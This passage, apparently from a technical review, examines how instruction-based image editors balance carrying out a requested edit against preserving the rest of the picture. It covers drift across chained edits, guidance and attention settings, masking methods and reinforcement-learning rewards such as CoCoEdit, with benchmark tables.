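On general edits, FLUX.1 Kontext lost two points of instruction following and gained only 0.07 of preservation, which fits a trade-off but is a very small gain for the loss. An untouched copy should get 5 for preservation, so the editor was still changing these pictures a good deal, but not as requested. MagicBrush, an older editor, did worse on both aims when the general instructions were in Chinese. An editor that does less of the requested edit therefore doesn't necessarily keep more of the picture.

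Three kinds of evidence would better show whether models trade preservation for following the instruction. A researcher could run one model on the same request many times, discard the failed edits, and check whether the more complete edits do more damage elsewhere. Varying a single setting, such as how strongly the model follows the instruction, would show the tradeoff for that model. If further training improves both preservation and instruction following, as it did in *CoCoEdit*, then the original model had not reached a point where improving one must worsen the other. Comparisons between two models would also be fairer if they measured preservation only on requests that both carried out, so that neither gets credit for preserving an input it failed to edit.

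### How small losses add up

People rarely stop at one edit. They remove the sign, then brighten the café, then change a jacket, and each time the editor usually starts from its own previous output. Suppose each edit keeps 98% of what should stay the same. After $n$ edits the share left is

$$0.98^n,$$

which is about 82% after ten edits and 67% after twenty. A loss that hardly anyone would notice once becomes obvious by the end.

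This formula assumes that each edit damages 2% of whatever is still intact. Real errors can also fall on the same place repeatedly, and then a consistent bias does much more damage than random noise of the same size. Suppose each pass changes every pixel by about 3 gray levels. If the errors are random and unrelated, their squares add, and the typical error after ten edits is $3\sqrt{10}$, or about 9 gray levels. If every pass makes the picture slightly warmer, the errors add directly and reach 30. In decibels, the picture goes from 39 after one edit to 29 after ten with random errors, or 19 with consistent ones.

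Returning to the original photograph and giving all the instructions at once avoids the build-up from successive edits, but editors are worse at following long instructions. In the English tests of *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass*, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 scored 4.61 for following general instructions and 2.80 for complex ones, most of which combine several edits.

### Comparing with the first image or the previous one

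Anyone evaluating a series of edits has to choose which earlier image to compare each output with. Comparing it with the previous output shows which edit caused the damage, but misses slow drift. If every edit makes a woman's nose 1% narrower, no single comparison will reveal a problem, but after ten edits her nose is nearly 10% narrower and she may look like someone else.

Comparing with the first image catches this, but the judge must allow for every change requested so far, which gets harder as the list grows. The first image also can't show whether later edits preserved something that an earlier edit added. If the second edit adds a cake and the fifth changes its icing, comparing with the first image won't reveal the change in icing, because that image has no cake.

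To score instruction following, *MTEdit* gives the judge the previous image, the new one and the latest instruction. To score preservation, it gives the judge the first image, the new one and all the instructions so far. This makes sense because the latest instruction applies to the latest picture, while the user wants to keep the content of the original. However, it leaves the cake's icing mostly unchecked unless the original instruction described it.

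### Scores after several edits

*MTEdit* reports that many earlier benchmarks use chains of only about three edits, including EdiVal-Agent (2025), which evaluates successive edits object by object. *MTEdit* uses 100 chains of eight edits, which are long enough for drift to show. The last column is a separate score for visual quality, the average of ratings from two models designed to judge how good a picture looks.

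| Editor (October 2026) | Following / preservation, fourth edit | Following / preservation, eighth edit | Visual quality (of 5), first → eighth edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 9.53 / 9.06 | 8.83 / 7.51 | 4.17 → 4.05 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 9.31 / 8.53 | 7.99 / 6.80 | 4.19 → 4.20 |
| GPT Image 2 | 8.62 / 7.82 | 7.11 / 5.81 | 4.22 → 4.17 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 8.31 / 7.51 | 6.87 / 5.56 | 4.12 → 4.05 |
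| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 9.34 / 7.69 | 6.38 / 4.52 | 4.27 → 3.75 |
| FLUX.2 klein 9B | 8.06 / 7.53 | 6.07 / 5.43 | 4.15 → 4.12 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 5.04 / 5.08 | 2.13 / 1.76 | 4.12 → 3.82 |

Part of this decline comes from the scoring rule. If either grade falls below 6, the benchmark counts the chain as failed and gives it zero on both aims for every later edit. An average of 4.52 could therefore mean moderate damage in every chain, or good results in half the chains and zeros in the rest.

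Dividing average preservation by average instruction following removes the effect of the zeros, because the rule sets both grades to zero together. For Seedream 5.0 Lite on the eighth edit, this ratio is 0.71. Instruction following can't exceed 10, so preservation averaged at most 7.1 in the chains that had not yet failed, compared with 9.6 on the first edit. For Nano Banana Pro, the limit is 8.5, down from 9.8. Preservation therefore declines over successive edits even in the chains that survive. Nano Banana Pro's decline is at least about 2% per edit, close to the rate in the 98% example above, though a judge's grades aren't literally shares of a picture.

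Visual quality hardly changes for most of these editors as edits accumulate. GPT Image 2's pictures look almost as good after eight edits as after one, but they resemble the original photograph less. A user who looks only at the latest output may not notice this.

*MTEdit* also tested whether training data contributes to the drift. Developers usually make examples of successive edits by running an editor on its own outputs, so the examples contain the accumulated damage. *MTEdit* instead had a closed model draw four successive stages side by side in one large image, then cut the image up. An eight-edit chain made this way feeds an output back in once instead of seven times. It then trained two copies of the same editor on 10,000 chains each, one on chains made the usual way and the other on chains cut from side-by-side images. Both sets used the same photographs and instructions. On the eighth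 edit, the copy trained on side-by-side images scored 4.44 for preservation and 4.22 for visual quality, compared with 3.84 and 3.96 for the other copy. An editor can therefore learn some of its drift from its training examples, though both copies still declined a lot.

Ma and colleagues (June 2026) counted how often all the edits in a chain of two to five succeeded. For Qwen's editor, success at removing objects fell from 78% for one edit to 43% for a whole chain, and success at changing colors fell from 83% to 67%. These falls are probably due to the number of edits that must all succeed, rather than to accumulating damage. If each removal succeeded independently 78% of the time, three in a row would succeed 48% of the time and four in a row 38%, so 43% is about what we'd expect without any damage. Only two kinds of task, counting (such as adding two apples) and replacing the background,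 had lower success rates than we'd expect from five independent edits, and both were only slightly lower.

The benchmark measures preservation only for single edits, because measuring it over a chain of edits would require someone to draw new masks on each editor's outputs after every edit. InstructEdit scored highest on preservation, but it succeeded at only 5% of removals and 4% of color changes.

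Yang and colleagues (March 2026) measured the background over several edits, in 260 conversations that averaged just over four edits and ran to as many as 16. All eight editors they tested preserved the background less well than in single edits. The LPIPS distance outside the edited region rose from 0.26 to 0.34 for Step1X-Edit and from 0.33 to 0.39 for Qwen-Image-Edit. They attribute the decline mainly to accumulated errors.

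However, they compared each output with a reference edit made by Nano Banana, not with the source. By the fourth edit, the reference contains three earlier changes. An editor that missed those changes will differ from the reference outside the current mask, even if it has damaged nothing. This may have happened with MGIE, an older editor that returned near-copies. Its distance was among the lowest for single edits, at 0.29, but doubled to 0.58 over several. Comparing the outputs with the source, and excluding every region that any instruction so far was meant to change, would separate damage from missed edits.

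## How the generation process and its settings shift the balance

Some of the damage that builds up over a series of edits would occur even if the user requested no changes. In *Déjà-VAE*, Libman, Ehrlich and colleagues (2026) asked the open-weight editor FLUX.2 klein to change nothing ten times in a row, using each output as the next input. By the end, the average LPIPS distance from the original photographs had reached 0.41, where 0 means no difference. Similar models sometimes make the opposite error and return a photograph untouched when the user asked for a change. Both failures stem partly from how these models generate pictures and partly from the examples they learn from, and several settings make one failure less likely but the other more likely.

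### Why editors drift

An editing model redraws the whole picture, and He and colleagues attribute over-editing to the lack of any built-in limit on where an edit applies. Every patch of the output can draw on every word of the instruction and on every other patch, and each step updates all the patches in the same way. An instruction to remove a sign can therefore also change a face at the other end of the street.

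The autoencoder adds errors of its own. In *FLUX.1 Kontext*, Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025) encoded and decoded 4,096 pictures without editing them. The PSNR was 31.1 decibels for their own autoencoder and 25.0 for an older one from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The typical errors were therefore about 7 and 14 gray levels per pixel. Repeated encoding and decoding makes the errors worse. When Libman and colleagues passed 179 images 25 times through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the PSNR fell by 12.5 decibels between the fifth pass and the last, so the typical error roughly quadrupled.

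Decoding can also spread an edit. Chen and colleagues point out that altering even a few numbers in the latent can change much of the decoded picture.

To separate the two sources of drift, Libman and colleagues also ran the ten do-nothing edits without decoding the picture between edits. The distance was still 0.34, so the editing network caused most of the drift. Correcting only one component helped little. The distance was 0.35 with a corrected autoencoder and 0.32 with a filter that undid the editor's smallest changes, but it fell to 0.16 with both. The filter restores parts of the previous latent, so without the corrected autoencoder it also restores any errors from the last round trip.

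Editing models also learn some unrequested changes from their training data. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) trained *InstructPix2Pix*, an early instruction-based editor, on image pairs made entirely with other models. GPT-3 wrote an instruction and a caption for the edited picture, and Stable Diffusion generated the before and after pictures from their captions. Without an extra step to keep the two pictures consistent, Stable Diffusion may produce quite different cats for "a picture of a cat" and "a picture of a black cat". An editor trained on such pairs would learn to replace a cat when asked to recolor it.

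Brooks and colleagues therefore generated 100 versions of each pair and kept at most four that passed several CLIP filters. One filter rejected pairs whose two pictures were too different. Another rejected pairs in which the change between the pictures didn't match the change between the captions. Without this filtering, the trained editor preserved less of the source.

Real photographs don't remove this problem. In *HorizonWeaver*, Soroco, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) trained an editor for driving scenes partly on pairs of photographs taken from nearly the same spot on different days, so a sunny picture and its rainy counterpart also showed different traffic. The instructions for these pairs therefore included removing all the vehicles and pedestrians, and separate prompts described each one to insert. If the instructions had mentioned only the rain, the model would have learned to change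 the traffic whenever it added rain.

### Why editors copy

Copying has a simple explanation in the training loss. Let $x$ be the latent of the finished edit and $y$ the latent of the source. During training, a flow model sees the mixture $z_t=(1-t)x+t\epsilon$ and has to predict $\epsilon-x$, which is the same as $(z_t-x)/t$. A network that always assumed the finished edit was identical to the source would predict $(z_t-y)/t$ instead. Its squared error would be

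$$\left\lVert\frac{z_t-y}{t}-\frac{z_t-x}{t}\right\rVert^2=\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{t^2}.$$

The error from copying the source is zero wherever the finished edit matches it. If the edited sign covers 2% of the photograph, copying gives a perfect prediction on roughly the other 98%, and nearly all of the loss comes from the sign. The error is also smallest when $t$ is close to 1 and the mixture is almost pure noise. Generation starts there and settles the coarse structure of the picture early, so the loss penalizes copying least when copying most influences the result.

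Training ultimately favors making the edit because it gives a lower loss than copying. Copying is most likely when the network can't determine what the instruction means or where to apply it. The *InstructPix2Pix* experiments fit this explanation. When Brooks and colleagues trained on fewer pairs, the editor made only subtle or stylistic changes, and its outputs stayed very close to the source.

Other training methods can also encourage copying. Soroco and colleagues also trained their editor to reverse its own edits and recover the original picture, which discourages needless changes. But an editor that never changes anything recovers the original perfectly, and they warn that a model trained only to reconstruct pictures may collapse into copying. They added a loss that favors outputs matching the description of the edited scene and penalizes outputs that still match the description of the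 source.

### Noise strength and borrowed attention

Before Brooks and colleagues trained a model on instructions, people edited pictures with ordinary text-to-image models. SDEdit, from 2021, adds noise to the source and then has the model remove it while following a caption of the desired result. In the notation of the straight-line path, generation starts from

$$z_s=(1-s)\,y+s\,\epsilon$$

instead of from pure noise. The *strength* $s$ sets the balance. At 0.3 the starting point is 70% source, and the model can change little more than texture and color. At 0.9 it is only 10% source, and the model can invent new objects but no longer has much to tell it whose face was in the picture.

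The same noise strength applies to the whole photograph, so enough noise to remove the sign is also enough to change the people beside it. Brooks and colleagues found that SDEdit worked reasonably well for style changes but struggled to preserve identity or edit a single object.

Prompt-to-Prompt (2022) instead controls the picture's layout. Image generators use *attention*, a mechanism that sets how much each patch draws on other patches and on the words of the prompt. Prompt-to-Prompt generates one picture, records its attention weights, and reuses them while generating a second picture from a slightly different prompt. The weights largely determine where things appear, so when the prompt changes from a girl on a horse to a girl on a dragon, the pose and landscape stay the same.

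The share of steps that reuse the weights has the opposite effect to SDEdit's strength, so raising it keeps more of the first picture. Brooks and colleagues used this method to make their training pairs, but found no way to choose the share from the captions alone, since replacing a horse with a dragon needs more freedom than recoloring the horse. They picked a random share between 10% and 90% for each of the 100 versions and used the filters to select among them.

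Prompt-to-Prompt needs a record of how the model generated the first picture, which a photograph doesn't have. *Inversion* creates a substitute by running the generation process backward, from the photograph to the noise that would have produced it. The choice of inversion method also affects the balance. In *Group Relative Attention Guidance for Image Editing*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested StableFlow, which inverts the source and feeds its features into the new picture through attention. A model judge gave it 8.9 out of 10 for consistency and 2.2 for following the prompt, scores that near-copies of the source might also get. With a different inversion method, consistency fell to 7.4 and prompt following rose to 5.4.

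### The two guidance scales in InstructPix2Pix

*InstructPix2Pix* gave the source and the instruction a setting each. It builds on *classifier-free guidance*, a technique in which the network makes one prediction with the prompt and another without it, and the program exaggerates the difference. For editing, the network makes three predictions at every step, and the program combines them:

$$\begin{aligned}\tilde\epsilon={}&\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing,\varnothing)\\&+s_I\left[\epsilon(z_t,c_I,\varnothing)-\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing,\varnothing)\right]\\&+s_T\left[\epsilon(z_t,c_I,c_T)-\epsilon(z_t,c_I,\varnothing)\right].\end{aligned}$$

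Here $\epsilon(\cdot)$ is the network's estimate of the noise in the current latent $z_t$, $c_I$ is the source image, $c_T$ is the instruction, and $\varnothing$ is a blank input. The first line is the prediction with neither input. The first bracket is the change in that prediction from adding the source, and the second is the further change from adding the instruction. The scales $s_I$ and $s_T$ multiply these two changes. To train the network to make predictions with blank inputs, Brooks and colleagues left out the source in 5% of training examples, the instruction in another 5%, and both in a further 5%.

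Consider a single number in the latent, at a point on the sign. Suppose the network predicts 0.20 with neither input, 0.50 with the source alone and 0.40 with both. At $s_I=1.5$ and $s_T=7.5$, the combined prediction is

$$0.20+1.5\times0.30+7.5\times(-0.10)=-0.10.$$

With both scales at 1, the result would be 0.40, the network's own prediction from both inputs. Raising $s_T$ from 7.5 to 10 moves the result from −0.10 to −0.35, further toward the instruction. Raising $s_I$ from 1.5 to 2 instead moves it from −0.10 to 0.05, back toward the source.

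Strong guidance causes over-editing through the same arithmetic. The instruction should make no difference at a point on a distant wall, but if it shifts the prediction there from 0.50 to 0.51, an $s_T$ of 7.5 increases that shift from 0.01 to 0.075. Guidance amplifies everything the network associates with the instruction, including changes that have nothing to do with the sign.

A higher $s_T$ gives a stronger edit, and a higher $s_I$ keeps more of the source's structure. *Focus on Your Instruction* (2023) notes that a high $s_I$ also weakens the instruction's effect and a high $s_T$ risks over-editing. Brooks and colleagues usually got the best results with $s_T$ between 5 and 10 and $s_I$ between 1 and 1.5, but they adjusted the scales for each picture.

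InstructPix2Pix measures the trade-off by holding the text guidance scale $s_T$ at 7.5 and varying the image guidance scale $s_I$ from 1.0 to 2.2. As similarity to the source rose, directional CLIP similarity, which measures how well the change in the image matches the change in the captions, fell. Varying SDEdit's strength produced the same pattern, but SDEdit preserved noticeably less of the source at any given directional similarity. Changing these settings only moved each model along its own trade-off, while training on editing pairs gave InstructPix2Pix a better trade-off than SDEdit's.

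### How current editors take in the source

*InstructPix2Pix* stacks the source latent on the noisy latent, so the network receives both as channels of a single input. FLUX.1 Kontext instead cuts each latent into patches, called tokens, and appends the source tokens to the output tokens in one sequence. Attention can then carry information from any source token to any output token. Batifol and colleagues also tried stacking, which did worse in their early experiments.

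Each token has three coordinates, $(t,h,w)$, where $h$ and $w$ give its position in the image. Output tokens have $t=0$ and source tokens have $t=1$, as if the source were another frame of a video. A patch of wall in the output therefore has the same $h$ and $w$ as the matching patch in the source, which should make the source patch easy for the model to find.

The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes how Qwen-Image-Edit encodes the source image twice. A vision-language model processes the image and the instruction together to produce a semantic encoding, which mainly helps the editor interpret the instruction. The autoencoder produces a second encoding with the pixel-level detail the editor needs to preserve the image.

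Neither encoding is enough alone. A semantic encoding might record that a woman in a green coat is standing next to a café, but not the exact shape of her nose. *BLIP3o-NEXT* (2025) encountered this limitation in a model that combines a semantic encoder with a diffusion model. It added the autoencoder's latent through attention and by attaching it to the noise, and using both methods gave the best consistency with the source.

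Zhang and colleagues think that reading the instruction with a vision-language model makes an editor more responsive but less consistent. In their tests, Qwen-Image-Edit scored 8.5 for following the prompt and 8.5 for consistency, while FLUX.1 Kontext, which uses ordinary text encoders, scored 6.9 and 8.9. The encoder may not explain these differences, because the two models also differ in size and training data, and other benchmarks rank Qwen-Image-Edit higher on preservation.

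### Turning up attention to the source

Zhang and colleagues also varied several settings within one model, Qwen-Image-Edit, including one of their own called *group relative attention guidance* (GRAG).

In attention, each output patch has a list of numbers called a query, and each source patch has one called a key. The better the query matches a key, the more the output patch takes from that source patch. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the keys in a layer cluster around a common average, which partly hides the differences between them. GRAG rescales the average $\bar k$ and each key's deviation from it separately:

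$$\hat k_i=\lambda\,\bar k+\delta\,(k_i-\bar k).$$

Setting both $\lambda$ and $\delta$ to 1 changes nothing. Raising $\delta$ exaggerates the differences between source patches. Attention weights grow exponentially with the match score, so if the right patch of wall scores 2 units above the average, it gets about $e^2=7.4$ times the weight of an average patch. With $\delta=1.15$, the gap grows to 2.3 and the ratio rises to about 10. The output then follows the details of the source more closely.

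The table compares three settings. The first is ordinary guidance with one scale, which Zhang and colleagues set to 4 by default. The second multiplies the finished attention weights, and the third is $\delta$. A model judge scored the results out of 10.

| Setting on Qwen-Image-Edit | Consistency | Prompt following | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 8.52 | 8.48 | 7.26 |
| Guidance 5 | 8.40 | 8.46 | 7.19 |
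| Guidance 3 | 8.63 | 8.40 | 7.28 |
| Guidance 1 | 8.77 | 7.68 | 6.83 |
| Attention weights × 7 | 8.83 | 8.22 | 7.22 |
| Attention weights × 10 | 9.11 | 6.78 | 5.96 |
| Attention weights × 16 | 9.24 | 4.52 | 4.00 |
| $\delta=1.05$ | 8.75 | 8.37 | 7.27 |
| $\delta=1.10$ | 8.95 | 7.96 | 6.99 |
| $\delta=1.15$ | 9.17 | 6.93 | 6.17 |

All three settings trade one aim for the other, so the two aims do conflict within this model. How much they conflict depends on the starting setting. Multiplying the attention weights by 7 raised consistency by 0.31 points and lowered prompt following by 0.26. Going from 7 to 16 raised consistency by another 0.41 but lowered prompt following by 3.70. Near the default, then, a user can preserve somewhat more of the input with little loss in prompt following. Moving in the other direction, by raising guidance from 4 to 5, lowered consistency without improving the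 edit. Zhang and colleagues used one random seed throughout, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

GRAG can also push a model away from copying. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, FLUX.1 Kontext returned the picture unchanged, but it made the edit when they applied GRAG to the keys for the instruction instead of those for the source. Across the benchmark, prompt following rose from 6.9 to 7.4 and consistency fell from 8.9 to 8.7.

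### Restricting the edit to a region

Guidance and attention settings act on the whole picture, while a mask can treat the sign and the wall differently. Pasting the original pixels back outside the mask, as Ilyosbekov did, removes drift there from every cause, including the autoencoder, but can leave a visible seam. Soroco and colleagues used a variant of this method to produce training pictures. They cut out a single car or pedestrian, edited the enlarged crop with Qwen-Image-Edit, and put it back with a blending method that smooths the colors across the join.

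A mask can also be applied during generation. Li, Xu and colleagues multiplied the last term of the two-scale formula by a mask, so that the instruction has no influence outside the edited region and the stray 0.01 on the wall becomes zero. They run the editor twice. The first output shows where the object was and where the new one went, and the second run uses both areas together as its mask. With *InstructPix2Pix*, their preservation score rose from 0.792 to 0.927, and their edit score rose slightly, from 0.318 to 0.334. The gains were smaller for editors that already preserved more of the input. The wall can still change, because the model continues to redraw it from the source.

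In April 2026, He and colleagues published *task-aware localization*, a method that finds the region to edit during generation, without a user's mask or extra training. It first checks which patches respond most to the relevant words of the instruction. The resulting map has gaps and may cover only the most noticeable part of a house. To fill in the rest, the method averages the network's internal features inside and outside the map, then assigns every patch to whichever average it resembles more. It looks for the region in the source, the output or both, depending on the kind of edit, as described earlier.

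Outside the region, the method replaces the developing picture with the source, after adding the amount of noise that belongs to that stage. With $M$ equal to 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and $\sigma_t$ as the current noise level, the new latent is

$$\hat z_t=M z_t+(1-M)\left[\sigma_t\,\epsilon+(1-\sigma_t)\,y\right].$$

He and colleagues did this at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 28, then let the model finish on its own so that it could blend the edges. They compared the method with GRAG on EdiVal-Bench, which has 572 photographs and nine kinds of edit. Higher is better in every column.

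| Editor | Instruction following | Consistency of other objects | Consistency of background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 70.80 | 86.51 | 93.78 |
| With GRAG | 67.31 | 91.17 | 95.49 |
| With task-aware localization | 71.15 | 91.78 | 96.96 |

GRAG improved consistency but lowered instruction following by 3.49 points. Localization improved consistency slightly more and raised instruction following by 0.35 points, an increase too small to mean much. With localization, removals succeeded more often and replacements slightly less often. On Step1X-Edit, which already preserved more of the input, both methods improved consistency by less than a point and neither reduced instruction following. GRAG's loss therefore depends on the editor, and probably on how strongly the method is applied.

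The difference between the two methods makes sense because GRAG ties the whole output more closely to the source, including the part that has to change. Localization doesn't constrain that part, so it can preserve the background without hindering the edit.

### When region methods fail

All these methods assume that the edit belongs in one part of the picture and that the rest of the output lines up with the source. The second assumption fails when the edit changes the viewpoint. He and colleagues found that their method's pictures then looked stitched together, because the preserved background followed the old camera angle and the edited part followed the new one. Restoring the source late in generation caused a similar but smaller problem. With a fourth correction at step 20, the new object had less time to blend in, and naturalness ratings fell slightly.

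If the editable region leaves out the sign's shadow, the shadow also stays unchanged. He et al. expand their regions moderately, which includes a shadow next to the object but not a reflection across the street.

*Déjà-VAE* filters changes by size, so it doesn't need a mask. It separates the latent into coarse and fine patterns, compares them with those from before the edit, and undoes every change below a threshold. This works well for objects because requested local edits tend to be strong and concentrated, while drift is weak and widespread. Libman and colleagues pasted ten objects into each scene, had FLUX.2 klein blend them in, and then had it remove them one by one. The full method reduced the final LPIPS distance from the original from 0.61 to 0.13. At the halfway point, about as many objects were recognizable with the method as without it (8.8 out of 10, compared with 8.7). The assumption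 that requested edits are local fails when the edit changes the whole picture.

Like drift, a change of lighting or style is widespread, and much of it can be just as faint. The filter weakened all six global edits that Libman and colleagues tried, and almost completely reversed the change of style. The method also estimates drift from the edit itself, so its threshold rises when the whole picture changes. Although the filter prevents over-editing in local edits, it causes under-editing in global ones, and a user would need to switch it off for an instruction like "make it evening".

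### Controls for ordinary users

People who run an open-weight editor can usually change the guidance scale, although developers have built guidance into some models. For example, Batifol and colleagues trained the open-weight version of FLUX.1 Kontext to imitate guided results, which avoids the extra predictions that guidance otherwise requires at each step. Users of commercial services can usually control only the wording of the request and sometimes a mask.

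A few services have offered a direct setting for preservation. In 2025, OpenAI added an input-fidelity option to its image interface. The high setting keeps more of the input's detail than the low setting, especially in faces and logos. The option serves a similar purpose to $s_I$, though OpenAI has not published how it works.

Providers also recommend explicitly asking the model to preserve the rest of the input. Google's 2025 prompting guide for its Gemini image models suggested naming the one element to change and then asking the model to keep everything else exactly the same. This is easy to try, and similar wording helps with code. It should help most when the model would otherwise interpret the request as allowing an optional change, such as brightening the room after removing a lamp.

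The wording of a prompt can't make the autoencoder more accurate or the network better at redrawing bricks. Libman and colleagues measured FLUX.2 klein's natural drift by repeating the instruction "Keep the image unchanged." ten times, and the pictures still drifted. Of these controls, only pasting the original pixels back guarantees that part of a photograph, such as the shoe in a product listing, stays exactly as it was.

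## Training editors to do the edit and leave the rest alone

Changing a setting usually improves either input preservation or instruction following and worsens the other, because the network itself stays the same. Further training changes the network, and most recent work that tries to improve both uses reinforcement learning, which scores a group of attempts at one request, often 12 or 16, and compares them. The editor learns only from score differences within the group, so it learns to protect a background only if attempts that damage it score lower than those that don't.

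### Rewards that favor one aim

*Uniworld-V2* (Li, Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Edit-R1, which takes its reward from a general-purpose vision-language model that scores each edit from 0 to 5. Edit-R1 averages the six possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, instead of using only the most likely one. If the model assigns a 60% probability to a 4 and 40% to a 5, the average is 4.4. This average agreed with human preferences on 75% of pairs, compared with 61% for the scores the model gave directly.

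In Edit-R1's own tests, training raised FLUX.1 Kontext's GEdit-Bench score from 6.00 to 6.74. In a survey that didn't cover preservation, people preferred the trained version to the original for both instruction alignment and image quality.

For *CoCoEdit*, Wu and colleagues retested the editor trained with Edit-R1 on their masked version of GEdit-Bench. It scored 7.11, up from 6.29 for the base model, but PSNR outside the mask fell from 24.2 to 19.0 decibels, which means the typical background error nearly doubled, from about 16 gray levels to 29. Volunteers who ranked the outputs on both editing quality and unnecessary changes placed the Edit-R1 version below the base model.

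The reward, rather than the training pictures, seems responsible. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen-Image-Edit on their own data with only a judge's reward, its editing score also rose, from 7.56 to 7.74, and PSNR fell from 19.5 to 18.2 decibels.

They then checked whether such a judge can detect background damage. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-32B 100,000 pairs of original and edited pictures, with a mask for each, and asked it to grade only the background. Its grades correlated at 0.04 with PSNR and −0.02 with SSIM, while PSNR and SSIM correlated at 0.70 with each other. The judge may be right to disagree with the metrics in some cases, since a harmless shift of a few pixels also lowers PSNR. But it gave 9 or 10 out of 10 even to some badly degraded backgrounds.

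A reward that favors preservation leads the model to copy the input instead of editing it. This happened to Zhao and colleagues, and also in the CoCoEdit run that gave equal weight to a judge's score and pixel similarity. Wu and colleagues explain that pixel similarity responds to much smaller differences than the judge's score does. If the judge gives every attempt in a group the same score, pixel similarity alone determines which attempt gets the highest reward, which favors the one that changes the input least.

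In *ProductConsistency*, Khanna, Yadav and Singh (2026) encountered copying while training an editor for advertisements. The editor had to place a product, such as a labeled bottle, in a new scene without altering the product. One of the rewards compared neural-network features of the product cropped from the source and from the output. The table shows how Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 performed after training with different rewards. The last two columns are GPT-5.1's grades out of 10, and its aesthetics grade also covers instruction following.

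| Reward | Product similarity (DINO-I) | Product consistency | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.71 | 8.46 | 8.25 |
| General editing judge | 0.78 | 8.76 | 8.31 |
| Similarity of cropped features | 0.88 | 9.09 | 5.39 |
| Similarity of captions, plus correct lettering | 0.80 | 8.89 | 8.34 |

The editor trained with the feature reward learned to reproduce its input instead of building the new scene, so it preserved the products best but made the worst advertisements. Khanna and colleagues got better results by having a model caption the product in the output and comparing that caption with the original product description. A separate reward checked the lettering on the label.

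An exact copy should also score well on captions and lettering, so it isn't obvious why this version didn't copy. One plausible reason is that captions are coarse. Once the bottle matches its description, copying more detail barely raises the caption score, whereas feature similarity can keep rising until the two crops are identical.

### How CoCoEdit works

CoCoEdit, published in February 2026, keeps the pixel measure but gives it less weight and adds two penalties that depend on where a change occurs. Its training data consists of about 40,000 requests for local edits, each with a source image and a mask, though the trained editor doesn't need a mask. To make each mask, a vision-language model locates the object, a segmentation model traces it, and the program widens the outline so that a replacement of a different shape still fits. Wu and colleagues kept only the best 8% or so of the candidates,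 judged by the clarity of the instruction, the accuracy of the mask and the prominence of the object.

The similarity reward is the average of two measures taken outside the mask:

$$r_{\text{sim}}=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{SSIM}+\tfrac12\min\left(1,\frac{\mathrm{PSNR}}{40}\right).$$

A background with a PSNR of 24 decibels and an SSIM of 0.83 scores about 0.72, and a perfect copy scores 1. The judge's reward, $r_{\text{judge}}$, is the average of its scores for the editing effect and visual quality. The combined reward is

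$$0.8\,r_{\text{judge}}+0.2\,r_{\text{sim}}.$$

Suppose the judge gives an unedited copy 0 for editing and 1 for quality, which average 0.5, and the copy's similarity score is 1. The judge gives a mediocre edit 0.6 and 0.8, which average 0.7, and that edit's similarity score is 0.65. If the judge's average and the similarity score have equal weights, the copy scores higher, 0.75 to 0.68. If the judge's average has a weight of 0.8 and similarity has 0.2, the edit scores higher, 0.69 to 0.60. In practice, training was stable with judge weights from 0.7 to 0.9.

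A single number per picture still can't tell the network which part of the picture to fix. The program therefore converts each attempt's reward into a value $r$ between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is average for the group, and trains the network to minimize

$$r\left[\mathcal L^{+}+\lambda_{\text{out}}\max(0,\,d_{\text{out}}-\tau_{\text{out}})\right]+(1-r)\left[\mathcal L^{-}+\lambda_{\text{in}}\max(0,\,\tau_{\text{in}}-d_{\text{in}})\right].$$

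Minimizing $\mathcal L^{+}$ pulls the network toward the attempt, and minimizing $\mathcal L^{-}$ pushes it away. The distances $d_{\text{out}}$ and $d_{\text{in}}$ measure how far the predicted latent is from the source's latent outside and inside the mask. The two $\lambda$ values set the strength of the penalties.

The outside penalty matters most for good attempts, where $r$ is high. It applies to background changes beyond a small tolerance $\tau_{\text{out}}$, which allows for imprecise mask edges. The inside penalty matters most for poor attempts, which Wu and colleagues say often under-edit. It applies when the region to be edited changes too little.

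Removing a person requires changing more pixels than altering their pose does. Wu and colleagues therefore set $\tau_{\text{in}}$ for each attempt to the amount by which that attempt changed the region. Taken literally, this makes the threshold zero for an exact copy of the input, so the inside penalty can't act on this most extreme form of under-editing, and the judge's reward has to discourage it.

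### CoCoEdit's results

Wu and colleagues trained two base models, FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit, with Edit-R1 and with MotionNFT, a variant of Edit-R1 that rewards correct movement. They then compared the trained versions with the base models. The human rank is the average place volunteers gave each version, out of three for FLUX.1 Kontext and four for Qwen-Image-Edit. PSNR is measured in decibels, outside the mask.

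| Editor | GEdit-Bench score | PSNR | Human rank | ImgEdit-Bench score | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 6.29 | 24.2 | 2.1 | 3.43 | 19.6 |
| with Edit-R1 | 7.11 | 19.0 | 2.6 | 3.51 | 15.7 |
| with CoCoEdit | 6.94 | 25.3 | 1.6 | 3.52 | 20.7 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 7.56 | 19.5 | 2.7 | 3.70 | 17.6 |
| with Edit-R1 | 7.75 | 18.4 | 3.3 | 3.72 | 16.1 |
| with MotionNFT | 7.71 | 18.7 | 2.9 | 3.71 | 17.1 |
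| with CoCoEdit | 7.75 | 22.3 | 1.4 | 3.79 | 19.1 |

CoCoEdit improved both scores for both base models. For Qwen-Image-Edit, the typical background error on GEdit-Bench fell from about 27 gray levels to 20. FLUX.1 Kontext's error fell less, from 16 to 14. Its CoCoEdit version still followed GEdit-Bench instructions less well than its Edit-R1 version. The largest gap was in retouching people, where CoCoEdit scored 6.01 and Edit-R1 scored 6.79.

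CoCoEdit's training on local edits, with a reward for unchanged backgrounds, does not seem to have made the editors worse at changing the whole picture. On GEdit-Bench, scores for style changes rose from 6.67 to 6.99 for Qwen-Image-Edit and from 5.69 to 5.76 for FLUX.1 Kontext. However, Edit-R1 raised FLUX.1 Kontext's style score to 6.55, so CoCoEdit's training may have limited the improvement.

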